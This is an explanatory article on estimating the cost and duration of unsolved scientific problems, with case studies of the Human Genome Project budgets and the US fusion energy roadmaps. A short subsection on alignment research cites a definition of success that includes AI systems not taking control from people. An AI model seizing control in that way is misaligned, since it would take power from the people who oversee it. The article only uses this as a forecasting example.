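# Methods for Estimating the Cost and Duration of Solving an Unsolved Scientific Problem

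## What it means to put a price and a date on an unsolved problem

Estimating the cost and duration of solving an unsolved scientific problem means setting a budget and a date for a goal that nobody yet knows how to reach. Governments, companies and scientists have done this for the human genome sequence, fusion power, the atomic bomb and a cure for cancer, with very uneven results. Engineers add up the cost and time of each task, planners compare a new project with the record of old ones, statisticians reason from the money or time already spent without success, and forecasters collect experts' guesses.

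An unsolved problem, in the sense used here, is a one-off question or goal for which no known procedure is sure to give the answer. This makes its cost hard to estimate. Giving a laptop to every child in the world would be expensive, but the cost is fairly easy to estimate by multiplying the price of one delivered laptop by the number of children. The first thousand deliveries test the unit price, and errors about single villages partly cancel in the total. Developing a fusion plant that sells electricity at a competitive price doesn't consist of repeated units like this. Engineers have to find a working design only once, so there are no earlier successes to average. Splitting the work into parts is of limited help, because a single part may hold nearly all the difficulty, and a team that solves nine sub-problems out of ten may have learned very little about the tenth.

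*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) places a railway between two extremes, cash transfers to very poor people and Fermat's last theorem. With cash transfers, each further percent of progress does about as much good as the last. A railway is worth nothing until it is finished, but planners can estimate its cost to within a factor of two or three. Fermat's last theorem was also worth little until someone completed the proof, and Fermat could not have said whether that would take six months or three centuries. Since the railway also has an all-or-nothing payoff, the open problem differs from it in having an unknown cost.

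The change from one extreme to the other is gradual. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, the RAND Corporation economists Marshall and Meckling (1962) compared early and late estimates of production cost for 22 American weapon systems, which technical experts had sorted by the size of the advance each one attempted. For small advances, the late estimate averaged 1.3 to 1.4 times the early one, depending on which of two analysts adjusted the figures. The ratio was 1.7 to 1.8 for medium advances and 3.4 to 5.0 for large ones. The groups are small (six, six and ten systems) and the data were messy. Marshall and Meckling also left out the search for new principles, though they did not think it any more predictable. An open problem probably requires a larger advance than any they studied.

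### Difficulty, cost to date and duration

The difficulty of a problem is the total resources people will have spent on it by the time it is solved, which nobody knows beforehand. Cost to date is what they have already spent, and remaining cost is the difficulty minus the cost to date. Remaining cost is what matters for a decision today, because no decision can recover money already spent. Duration is the time until cumulative spending reaches the difficulty.

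Duration therefore depends on how fast the money arrives. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, points out that if annual spending has long grown at a steady rate, total spending to date grows at that rate as well. If solving a problem requires total spending of ten times the amount spent so far, the solution is about 47 years off with spending growing at 5 percent a year, and about 24 years off at 10 percent. This assumes that a dollar buys the same progress however quickly it is spent, which is doubtful. Such a date is a conditional forecast, such as "a working plant in 24 years, if funding grows by 10 percent a year".

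### Why one figure is not enough

For an ordinary government programme, the range of likely costs behind a single estimate can be modest. One programme in *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), had a point estimate of $2.47 billion. Once analysts allowed for its risks, that sum had only about a 15 percent chance of being enough. A 50 percent chance required $2.61 billion, and an 80 percent chance required $2.79 billion.

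Open problems spread much wider. Suppose a funder gives a problem these chances:

| Difficulty | Probability |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% |
| $100 million | 20% |
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | 20% |
| $100 billion | 5% |

The median is $1 billion. The mean is about $7.5 billion, and $5 billion of that comes from the one case in twenty where the cost reaches $100 billion. Which figure to use depends on the funder. A foundation with exactly $1 billion needs the probability that its money will be enough, which here is 75 percent. A government that intends to fund many such problems, whatever each one costs, should plan with the mean.

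Suppose the billion has been spent and the problem is still unsolved. Only the two most expensive cases remain possible, at odds of four to one, and the expected total rises to $28 billion. In an ordinary programme, according to GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*, estimates tend to become more certain as actual costs replace guesses. Here the spending has only ruled out the cheaper cases, and the standard deviation has risen from about $22 billion to $36 billion.

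The numbers are invented, but the lopsided shape is common. GAO's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* explains that total programme cost tends towards a lognormal distribution, which has a long right-hand tail, because large overruns are more likely than large underruns. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) examined 5,392 information technology projects and found many small overruns and a fat tail of extreme ones. Most of those projects presumably relied on familiar methods, so research is unlikely to be less prone to extreme overruns.

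The table also omits the possibility that no solution exists. If there is even a small chance of that, the mean cost is not finite. The usual remedy is to give separate estimates of the probability that a solution exists and the distribution of cost if one does.

Treating a best guess as certain also distorts the case for extra money. If the guess is that the world will fall just short of a solution and that extra money would close the gap, the money seems to be worth the full value of the solution. But finm argues that it is worth only that value multiplied by the probability that the difficulty lies inside the gap, which may be small. Cotton-Barratt replied that the error can also run the other way, because a guess that puts the solution out of reach makes any effort look worthless, although the problem may be easier than the guess.

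### Plans, records and prices

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he and a team began writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools in the 1970s. After about a year, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team took eight.

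The two-year figure was an inside view, an estimate built from the details of the plan. Fox's second answer was an outside view, which ignores those details and relies on the results of a reference class, a set of past projects similar enough to predict the results of a new one. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke, and he claims only that an outside view based on a well-chosen class puts the estimate in the right region.

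The story also shows selection bias, the error that comes from studying only what people remembered, funded or finished. Someone who looked only at completed textbooks would have found that they took seven to ten years, but would have missed the 40 percent chance of never finishing. A history of solved scientific problems has the same flaw because it omits the problems that remain unsolved.

A one-off problem can still have a reference class. A cure for a disease may need discovering only once, but there are records of many past searches for cures. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, but adds that most projects are new only to the people planning them. Planners also have reason to distrust their sense that a problem is new. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold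 forecasts*, describe a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) cites research in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than others.

Comparisons with the past also require constant dollars, which are sums adjusted for inflation to the prices of one stated year. In the RAND sample, the price level rose by 28 percent on average between the first estimate and the last, so a system first estimated at $100 million could reach $128 million through inflation alone. The proper measure of an overrun is the actual cost divided by the estimate made at the time of the decision, both in constant dollars.

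### What it costs, what it is worth, what someone will pay

People often answer one of these questions with a figure that belongs to another. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2005), the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel value a cure for cancer, "if one is feasible", at about $50 trillion to current and future Americans. Their published paper, *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), values a 1 percent cut in cancer mortality at nearly $500 billion. Both figures estimate worth, so they would be the same whether the cure cost $10 billion or $10 trillion to find.

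The value of solving a problem is often easier to estimate than the cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million at which US agencies commonly value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers. Dave Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and reports that the best amount was zero in about a third of the simulated scenarios. The result depends heavily on how effective the spending would be, which Jones has to assume. In place of an estimate of what reducing the risk would cost, his simulations let the share of the avoidable risk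 removed by spending a full year's GDP range from 0 to 99 percent.

Deciding whether to spend more on a problem requires considering both the cost of solving it and the value of a solution. In a deliberately rough example, Cotton-Barratt supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, that success would bring $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. He divides the expected annual benefit, $500 billion, by annual spending times the natural logarithm of 100, and gets about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

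Even at such a ratio, the work may not be funded, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the funder. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in American business since the Second World War captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations. At that average rate, a firm that found the $50 trillion cancer cure would collect about $1.1 trillion. A public agency faces a different limit, which GAO calls affordability. A programme is affordable if it fits within the agency's overall projected budget.

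### What counts as solved

These figures mean little until someone specifies what the money is supposed to achieve. Four standards for success are in common use, and the dates for meeting them can be decades apart.

| Standard | Fusion power | A malaria vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of principle | A reaction releases more energy than went into heating the fuel | A candidate protects some volunteers |
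| Working prototype | One plant feeds the grid | One vaccine passes its trials |
| Affordable product | Plants sell power at a competitive price | Health services can buy enough for everyone at risk |
| End of the harm | Fusion has replaced fossil fuels | Malaria no longer kills people |

Ordinary costing applies again in the lower rows, since building the fiftieth plant or vaccinating the millionth child is a repeated task. Most of the deep uncertainty is in the higher rows. Kahneman's team finished its textbook after eight years, but no school ever used it, which shows how far the standards can diverge.

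Marshall and Meckling complained that engineers called projects "technically feasible" without naming a cost or a date. Almost anything that breaks no physical law is feasible at some price and time, so nobody could prove such a statement wrong. Cost, time and performance trade off against one another, so predicting one requires stated values for the other two. They also wanted estimators to cost the performance required rather than the current plan for achieving it, because plans change. If a guidance system meant to weigh a few hundred pounds ends up weighing a ton, or a programme planned around fifteen test articles needs forty-five, an estimator who costed the plan can say that he had costed a different project.

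### Alignment research

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the goals their developers intend. Unlike fusion research, it has a deadline. More money for fusion mainly brings the answer forward, and each year gained is worth a year of benefits. Cotton-Barratt, in his reply to finm, says the main exception to this pattern is a solution that people need by a particular time. Alignment looks like such a case, because companies build more capable AI on their own budgets and schedules, whether or not the safety work has kept up. A $10 billion research programme that spends $500 million a year takes twenty years. If the systems it was meant for arrive in ten, the programme will be too late even if its cost estimate was exactly right. The estimator therefore needs uncertain dates for both the solution and the AI, and the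 chance that the solution comes first.

An estimate for solving the AI alignment problem depends on what counts as solving it. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines a solution as building superintelligent AI agents, becoming able to use their main beneficial abilities safely, and gaining the main benefits without AI systems taking control from people. Never building such agents would count as avoiding the problem, and building them but being able to use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematics research, would count as handling it. Carlsmith sets aside stricter standards, such as safety at every level of capability or safety that lasts forever, partly because safe superintelligent systems could help meet those later. An estimator who adopts his definition has to estimate only the work needed before that help is available, which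 is a much smaller job than achieving permanent safety.

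## Adding up the work: the Human Genome Project

Bottom-up estimation calculates the cost of reaching a goal from the work required. The estimator divides the goal into units, finds the cost of one unit and multiplies it by the number of units. The estimator then adds whatever the unit cost leaves out, such as new tools, training, administration and a contingency (a reserve for things that go wrong). Dividing the total work by the size of the workforce gives a duration.

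Biologists used this method in the 1980s to plan the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003. Its main aim was to read the order of the about 3 billion chemical bases in one set of human chromosomes. The project is a useful test of the method because its planners left written estimates, which differed by a factor of about 30, and the US government published what it spent.

The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) estimates the cost of sequencing from one worker's annual output. A skilled worker in a well-equipped laboratory could produce 50,000 to 100,000 bases of finished sequence a year. Employing that worker cost about $100,000 a year, including supplies and overhead, so each base cost $1 to $2. At the faster rate, the human genome's 3 billion bases would take 30,000 person-years and cost $3 billion. Nobody had yet sustained that rate,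 and the slower one would double the cost. The Council also thought biologists would need the genomes of other species to make sense of the human one, which would bring the total to about 6 billion bases and at least $6 billion.

### From a unit price to a budget

That calculation covers only sequencing, and it allows for neither unforeseen problems nor better methods. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, priced the rest of the project part by part in a 1988 report. It held a workshop, wrote to more than 150 experts, received over 70 replies and sent a draft to more than 100 reviewers. These were the main items:

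| Item | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Genetic maps (the order of inherited markers) | $6 million |
| Physical maps (DNA fragments stored in order) | $10 million, rising to $20 million, then back to $10 million |
| Sequencing | $30 million from the third year |
| New technology | $10 million, rising to $100 million |
| Computing | $12 million, later 15% of the budget |
| Training | $4 million, rising by $2 million a year |
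| Quality control | Nothing at first, rising by $1 million a year |
| Administration | 5% of the budget |

The budget's sequencing line is itself a bottom-up estimate. OTA assumed that laboratories would sequence one small chromosome of 50 million bases a year, reading each base three times at 20 cents a reading. The total budget rose from $47 million in the first year to $228 million in the fifth, when sequencing made up only 13 percent.

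The first estimate for storing DNA samples was more than $250 million, but it fell about tenfold after OTA consulted specialists at an existing repository. Workshop participants estimated administration at 1 to 3 percent of the budget, and OTA raised this to 5 percent after looking at what federal research agencies spent. The budget had no line for contingency.

OTA projected budgets only five years ahead because the technology was too uncertain: "It is not useful to project budgets beyond then." It warned that even the sequencing figure for those five years "could prove wildly high or low".

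### Five estimates in four years

OTA also collected four earlier estimates. Three came from Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, who wanted to found a genome institute there; Christian Burks of Los Alamos National Laboratory; and Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who had helped invent DNA sequencing. The fourth came from the Health and Environmental Research Advisory Committee's *Report on the Human Genome Initiative* (1987), written for the Department of Energy.

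| Date and source | Estimate | Assumption about technology |
|---|---|---|
| November 1984, Sinsheimer | $25 million to start, then about $100 million over 10 to 20 years | Sequencing speed keeps growing exponentially |
| March 1986, Burks | $0.5 to $2.5 billion | Some advances in sequencing |
| Mid-1986, Gilbert | $3 billion, or 30,000 person-years | Existing methods only |
| April 1987, Department of Energy advisers | $1.02 billion | Automation brings sequencing down to 1 cent a base |
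| February 1988, National Research Council | $200 million a year for about 15 years | Two successive fivefold improvements |

Most of the spread comes from the last column. Sinsheimer proposed 50 technicians working for 10 to 20 years, or 500 to 1,000 person-years. Gilbert's estimate was at least 30 times as high because he allowed for no improvement. Burks counted 3,505 person-years, or about $350 million at the usual $100,000 per person-year, and then allowed for equipment and overruns. The top of his range is seven times the labour cost, a far larger margin than any other planner on the list allowed.

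The Department of Energy's advisory committee showed how much the cost of sequencing depended on the price per base. It planned to sequence both strands of the DNA as a check, which made 6 billion bases. This would cost $6 billion at the $1 a base that commercial laboratories charged, $1 billion with Japanese machines at 17 cents, and $60 million with future automation at 1 cent. The committee counted on the lowest price and set aside $500 million to develop the technology. The $60 million excluded preparing the DNA fragments and putting them in order, which the committee thought would probably account for half the final cost of sequencing.

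The $1.02 billion was also only the sum of the yearly budgets up to 1995, not the price of a whole genome. The committee expected a complete map of every chromosome by then, along with an essentially complete sequence of at least one and the capacity to sequence 10 million bases a day. Sequencing the 6 billion bases at that rate would take 600 days.

The National Research Council also arrived at $3 billion, but calculated it differently from Gilbert. It budgeted $200 million a year for 15 years. Each year, $120 million would pay for 1,200 people, $55 million for buildings and equipment, and $25 million for shared services such as data and sample storage. Gilbert's $3 billion would have paid only for sequencing with the methods of 1986, while the Council's would also pay for maps, other species and better methods. Two fivefold improvements would cut the price of sequencing a base from $1 or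 $2 to between 4 and 8 cents.

OTA called Gilbert's $3 billion estimate "obsolete within days" because the California Institute of Technology announced an automated sequencing machine just after the conference where he presented it. That judgment was premature, since two years later the National Research Council still put the cost at $1 to $2 a base. The Council explained that sequencing has many steps, so speeding up one rarely speeds up the whole process by as much, and that most of the time went into preparing the DNA. Experts told OTA that the price would fall to 20 or 30 cents by the end of 1988. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos report in *The Human Genome Project* (2003) that the project's later goal was 25 cents per finished base, and that it had reached about 9 cents by November 2002. The figures may not cover the same steps, but the experts seem to have correctly predicted a large fall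 in price, though they expected it much too soon.

Some scientists estimated how long the work would take without estimating its cost. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* reports that the Nobel laureate David Baltimore expected the sequence to take 100 years, and adds that this would have been about right if technology had stayed at its 1985 level. The accuracy of his estimate also depends on the number of workers. Gilbert's 30,000 person-years would take 300 people 100 years, but would take the National Research Council's 1,200 people only 25.

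### What the project cost

The yearly figures in the Department of Energy's *Budget* cover that department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The figures for 1988 to 2003 add up to about $3.8 billion, unadjusted for inflation. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that led the project, gives a much lower official total of about $2.7 billion, and its *The Human Genome Project* specifies that this is in 1991 dollars.

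Inflation explains most of the gap. Adjusting each year's spending with the US consumer price index reduces the $3.8 billion to about $3.2 billion in 1991 dollars. Excluding spending before the formal start in October 1990 and after the announcement of success in April 2003 reduces it further, to about $2.9 billion. The rest may come from the choice of index, since biomedical research prices rose faster than consumer prices. The $2.7 billion could also be mislabelled, because NIH's share alone, unadjusted for inflation, comes to that amount for 1990 to 2003, and NHGRI's FAQ page describes the figure as the cost to NIH.

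US spending from 1988 to 2003 was about $2.8 billion in 1988 dollars. The National Research Council had estimated $3 billion, so the project cost slightly less than the estimate, with a ratio of actual to estimated cost of about 0.9. This leaves out substantial spending by other countries. NIH paid only 50 to 60 percent of the cost of the first draft of the sequence.

All these totals cover much more than sequencing the human genome, including maps, new technology, studies of disease, programme management, and the genomes of yeast, worms, flies and mice. Each agency also set aside 3 to 5 percent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. NHGRI estimates that the draft human sequence cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million. With mapping and earlier work included, it estimates that the human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

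By then the price of repeating the work had fallen much further. NHGRI estimated that a second genome of the same kind would have cost about $50 million in 2003. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* puts the cost of sequencing a genome at $562 in May 2022. This is a narrower measure, because it leaves out assembling the sequence and uses an existing genome as a guide.

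### What counted as finished

The planners aimed to finish by 2005, and in April 2003 the project's leaders announced that they had finished two years early. According to Collins and colleagues, the goal was to sequence 95 percent of the part of the genome that contains genes, with no more than one error in 10,000 bases. The project reached 98 percent. The finished sequence covered 92 percent of the whole genome and had fewer than 400 gaps, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. The missing stretches were mostly complex or highly repetitive DNA that the methods of the time could not read. Another group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, filled them in March 2022.

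The standard had changed since 1988. The National Research Council would have accepted one error in 1,000 bases in the initial sequence, but the project allowed only one in 10,000. However, the project could leave out the most difficult regions, which planners had seen could be expensive. The Council warned that isolating the last 10 to 15 percent of the DNA fragments might cost as much as isolating all the others, and OTA thought that the last 10 percent of the physical maps might take half the effort or more.

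The working draft, which covered 90 percent of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps, was ready in June 2000. The finished sequence came in 2003 and the gapless one in 2022. The target was 2005, so the project was five years early, two years early or 17 years late, depending on which version counts as completion.

### Why adding up worked here

Sequencing the genome was barely an open problem in the sense used earlier, because a procedure that would produce most of the answer already existed, though it was too slow and expensive. The National Research Council described sequencing as ideally "an exercise of production, not of research". The longest continuous piece of human DNA sequenced so far was 150,000 bases, about one part in 20,000 of the genome, but that was enough to measure a price per base. The number of bases in the genome was also known, and laboratories could easily divide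 the work by chromosome.

The same method would have failed completely a few years earlier. Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project* (1991) describes how Gilbert's group worked out its first DNA sequence between 1972 and 1974. Two highly competent investigators took two years to sequence 24 bases, or six bases per person-year. At that rate, the estimate for the whole genome would have been 500 million person-years, or $50 trillion at $100,000 per person-year. Faster methods followed in 1977. By 1987 a good worker was sequencing about ten thousand times as many bases per year, and the calculation had begun to give meaningful estimates.

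The planners also treated the unit price as something that could be lowered. The National Research Council rejected starting large-scale sequencing at once as too slow and expensive. It recommended grants for projects that could improve speed or cost five- to tenfold, along with trial runs of about a million bases. The agencies broadly followed this advice and left most of the sequencing until late in the project. Wetterstrand and LoTempio show that NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres grew from $23 million in 1996, less than a tenth of all US spending on the project that year, to $199 million in 2002. Most of the sequencing money was thus spent after the price had fallen, and Collins and colleagues write that without the new technologies the project would have been far from complete in 2003.

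### How much of the match was luck

Gilbert's $3 billion estimate matched the project's actual spending mostly by coincidence. The draft and the finishing work together cost about $450 million, or 15 cents a base, so his price of $1 a base was nearly seven times too high. His scope was also far too narrow, because he priced only one pass through the human genome, and most of the eventual spending went on other things. The two errors were similar in size and offset each other. As an estimate for the human sequence alone, $3 billion would have been too high by a factor of three to six.

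The National Research Council deserves more credit because it budgeted for the maps, the other species and the new tools, and the two fivefold improvements it assumed implied a price not far from the 9 cents the project eventually reached. Even so, agreement on total cost is weak evidence of forecasting skill here, because Congress and the agencies used the estimate to set the budget and the scientists then spent roughly what they were given. If sequencing had stayed expensive, the project would probably have produced less sequence for the same money, at least until someone asked Congress for more. A harder test is to compare the forecast with what the money bought and when.

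The Department of Energy's advisers did worse on that test. They had recommended spending $1.02 billion by the end of 1995, and the two US agencies spent $1.04 billion by then, although inflation had reduced its value by about a fifth and some of it went to other organisms. The genetic map was ready in September 1994, but the physical map took until October 1998, and scientists did not finish sequencing the first human chromosome until December 1999. The advisers' schedule was three or four years too short, even though the project received nearly the budget they had asked for.

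The 2003 finish was far from certain even late in the project. By February 1999, laboratories had spent about half the eventual US money and sequenced less than 15 percent of the genome. At the average pace up to then, they would have finished in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Francis Collins, who led the NIH side of the project, then proposed bringing the working draft forward by 18 months. This required roughly a tenfold increase in output within a few months, although earlier attempts to increase output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. The new sequencing machines performed poorly at first, and Collins and his co-authors, who all helped to run the project, recall moments of great anxiety that it might fail.

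Competition was part of the reason for the rush. A private company, Celera Genomics, had been founded in May 1998 to sequence the human genome, and the public laboratories feared that scientists might have to pay to see the result. *Notes from a Revolution* argues that the project would probably not have finished so early without Celera. The National Research Council's 1988 plan did not account for a competitor.

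## Dates that depend on the budget: the fusion energy plans

Fusion researchers have usually planned with a staged roadmap, a list of machines to build in order, each meant to answer questions that must be settled before the next can be built. They use roadmaps because they have no unit of work to price, unlike the genome planners, who could multiply a price per base by a known number of bases. The planner estimates the cost of each machine and the research around it, and sets tests that must succeed before construction of the next one starts. The yearly budget then determines when each machine can be started, and the finish date is the year the last one begins operating. A roadmap therefore gives a separate finish date for each assumed budget.

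Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The fuel that fuses most easily is a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, heated to about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, which loses its heat if it touches a wall. The leading design, the tokamak, is a hollow ring in which magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the walls. Researchers' first target was breakeven, the point at which the fusion reactions release as much energy as it takes to create the conditions for them.

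### The 1976 plan

The US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) set out the method in unusual detail in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). It planned forward from the experiments of the day and backward from a finished demonstration plant. The backward pass produced a list of 21 areas of physics and engineering, such as heating, materials and maintenance, each of which had to go through four levels of testing. In the reference case, the main line of machines was as follows:

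| Machine | Construction cost | Starts operating |
|---|---|---|
| Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), the first to burn deuterium and tritium | $228 million, including expected inflation | 1981 |
| Prototype or ignition test reactor | $400 million in 1978 dollars | 1985 |
| Engineering and materials test reactor | $500 million in 1978 dollars | 1988 |
| Experimental power reactor, the first to make net electricity | $800 million in 1978 dollars | 1991 |
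| Demonstration plant | $1.2 billion in 1978 dollars | 1998 |

These machines made up only about a fifth of the $15.5 billion total. Another $2 billion was to pay for building rival designs in case the tokamak performed worse than hoped, and $9 billion was to cover the research programme's yearly operating costs.

ERDA could not know how much Congress would provide, so it described five funding paths, which it called Logics. The totals, in 1978 dollars, cover the period from 1978 to the demonstration plant's first operation.

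| Path | Funding | Demonstration plant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | An arbitrary level of research | Perhaps never | No estimate |
| Logic II | Moderate growth; new projects wait for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Ample but limited; the reference case | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Money is a secondary constraint | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | All reasonable requests met at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

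Logic II would have taken twelve years longer than Logic IV and cost $1.5 billion more, because the laboratories' running costs add up every year. Logic V would have been the most expensive plan because ERDA would have built more rival designs in parallel and spent $4.9 billion on them. ERDA admitted that it could not say which plan was riskiest. A faster programme commits to each machine on less evidence, but a better-funded one can afford more overlap between machines.

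ERDA warned that at the pace of Logic I "a practical fusion power system might never be built". The rule that a problem is solved once total spending reaches its difficulty fails here because the machines are expensive and indivisible. Building the demonstration plant alone would have cost $360 million in the peak year. A program whose budget covers only salaries and existing experiments can run for a century without building the next machine.

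The dates also depended on experimental results. ERDA scheduled a formal assessment of the tokamak for 1979, of its main rival for 1982 and of the other designs for 1985. Reviewers would rate the physics and the engineering as good, fair or poor, and ERDA would use the ratings to decide what to build next. In ERDA's optimistic case, with Logic III funding throughout, the tokamak program would skip the prototype and reach a demonstration plant in 1995. In the pessimistic case, with the same funding, it would need another experiment and reach that stage in 2005. If the results were poor, ERDA would reassess in 1982, and it gave no demonstration date for that case. The physics could therefore change the date by at least ten years even with guaranteed funding. The 1998 date assumed one budget and one set of results, and ERDA did not estimate how likely these or the alternatives were.

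### What Congress paid

Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan and later ran the foundation Fusion Power Associates, blames insufficient funding for the lack of a fusion plant. His *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) compares the funding the plan required with what Congress provided. The table below makes the same comparison for five years. The actual budgets come from Dean and two GAO audits, *Fusion* (1979) and *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), and are adjusted here for inflation using the US consumer price index.

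| Fiscal year | Actual budget | In 1978 dollars | Logic II | Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $356 million | $320 million | $291 million | $430 million |
| 1983 | $466 million | $305 million | $389 million | $715 million |
| 1990 | $318 million | $159 million | $613 million | $746 million |
| 1995 | $365 million | $156 million | $600 million | $1,041 million |
| 1997 | $225 million | $91 million | $582 million | $703 million |

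In 1979 the programme's budget was still slightly above the Logic II budget. By 1995 it was about a quarter of the Logic II budget and 15 percent of the Logic III budget, and all of it would have paid for less than half of that year's planned work on the demonstration plant.

Congress had endorsed a similar schedule in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which called for an engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. The Act stated that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers", and that speeding up would require doubling the budget within seven years, not counting inflation. But it did not provide the money, which Congress still had to approve each year. The Department of Energy, which had taken over ERDA's work, had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according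 to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

By 1983 the budget was 24 percent below the funding path in the Act, and GAO found that the department had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant. The department instead planned a single reactor of intermediate size, after which industry would have to decide whether to go further.

### Later plans, later dates

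In 1987 congressional analysts thought a prototype commercial fusion reactor was at least three decades away. Technical results had been good, so they attributed the falling budgets to the end of the energy crisis and the federal deficit.

Three years later, eight senior figures in American fusion research, including Dean, drew up a cheaper plan. *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990) put the total cost at $29 billion in 1990 dollars, compared with $36 billion for the 1976 plan, which included $3 billion already spent by 1976. The country had spent $11 billion by 1990, which left $18 billion. Under the new plan, a demonstration plant could run in 2020 if the budget rose to about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s. At the 1990 budget of $318 million a year, spending the remaining $18 billion would have taken 57 years. In practice the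 work would have taken longer, because a slower programme has running costs for more years.

The total had fallen even though the machines had become more expensive. ERDA allowed $1.2 billion for a demonstration plant, or about $2.4 billion in 1990 dollars, while Baldwin and colleagues allowed $4 billion. They replaced ERDA's engineering test reactor and experimental power reactor, which together would have cost about $2.6 billion in 1990 dollars, with the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER), a joint project of several governments with an estimated capital cost of $4.9 billion. Their plan saved money by pursuing fewer designs and by sharing the cost of ITER, of which the United States would pay about $1.6 billion.

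The same year, a government advisory committee set 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, assuming the budget would reach $620 million in 1996. In 1995 a panel of presidential advisers called a demonstration plant by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040 reasonable goals if the budget was $366 million in 1996 and rose to $860 million by 2002. The panel also warned of a "strong probability" that budgets of this size would not be provided, according to AIP's *Details of PCAST Report on U.S. Fusion Energy Program* (1995). It proposed a reduced programme at $320 million a year. It also tried to design one at $200 million and concluded that this could not be done.

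Congress provided $244 million for 1996 and $225 million for 1997. The department's advisers then recommended a programme of fusion science with no target date for a demonstration plant. Omitting the date was realistic because the budget was close to Logic I.

The 1995 panel's warning addressed how likely Congress was to fund the program, which ERDA's plan had not done. A date that holds only if Congress pays becomes useful to an outsider once someone estimates that likelihood. If the panel had put the chance of full funding at one in ten, for example, readers could have seen that a plant by 2025 was at most slightly more likely than that, however good the physics.

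### Too little money, or too hard a problem?

ERDA forecast that a fusion plant would open in 1998 if the program received certain budgets and achieved certain results. The budgets never came, which is enough to explain why no plant opened that year but doesn't show that the money would have produced one. Because a conditional forecast can't be proved right or wrong when its conditions aren't met, only the parts of the plan that received funding can be fairly tested.

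TFTR is the clearest case because Congress funded it and Princeton built it. ERDA expected the laboratory to complete construction in mid-1981 for $228 million. Construction cost $314 million, 38 percent over budget, with part of the overrun probably due to the high inflation of those years. TFTR produced its first plasma in December 1982, about 18 months late. Overall, construction went fairly well. The plasma later reached a peak of 300 million degrees, more than twice what ERDA had asked for. Baldwin and colleagues calculated that the ratio of fusion power to heating power in the best machines had grown more than 10,000-fold in about 15 years.

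The scientific milestones slipped much further. According to GAO, officials told Congress in 1970 that researchers would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980. In 1973 they said the programme was slightly ahead of schedule and would reach breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 the expected date was the mid-1980s, by 1983 it was 1986, and by 1987 it was 1990. In the mid-1990s TFTR and the Joint European Torus, a larger machine in England, each produced more than 10 million watts of fusion power, but this was less than the power used to heat the plasma.

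The schedule slips of the 1970s are the most informative because funding was plentiful. Total fusion funding from 1974 to 1979 was nearly one and a half times what the government had spent in the previous 23 years, yet the expected date for breakeven slipped by more than five years. The slips after 1980 are harder to interpret because tight budgets also delayed work on existing machines.

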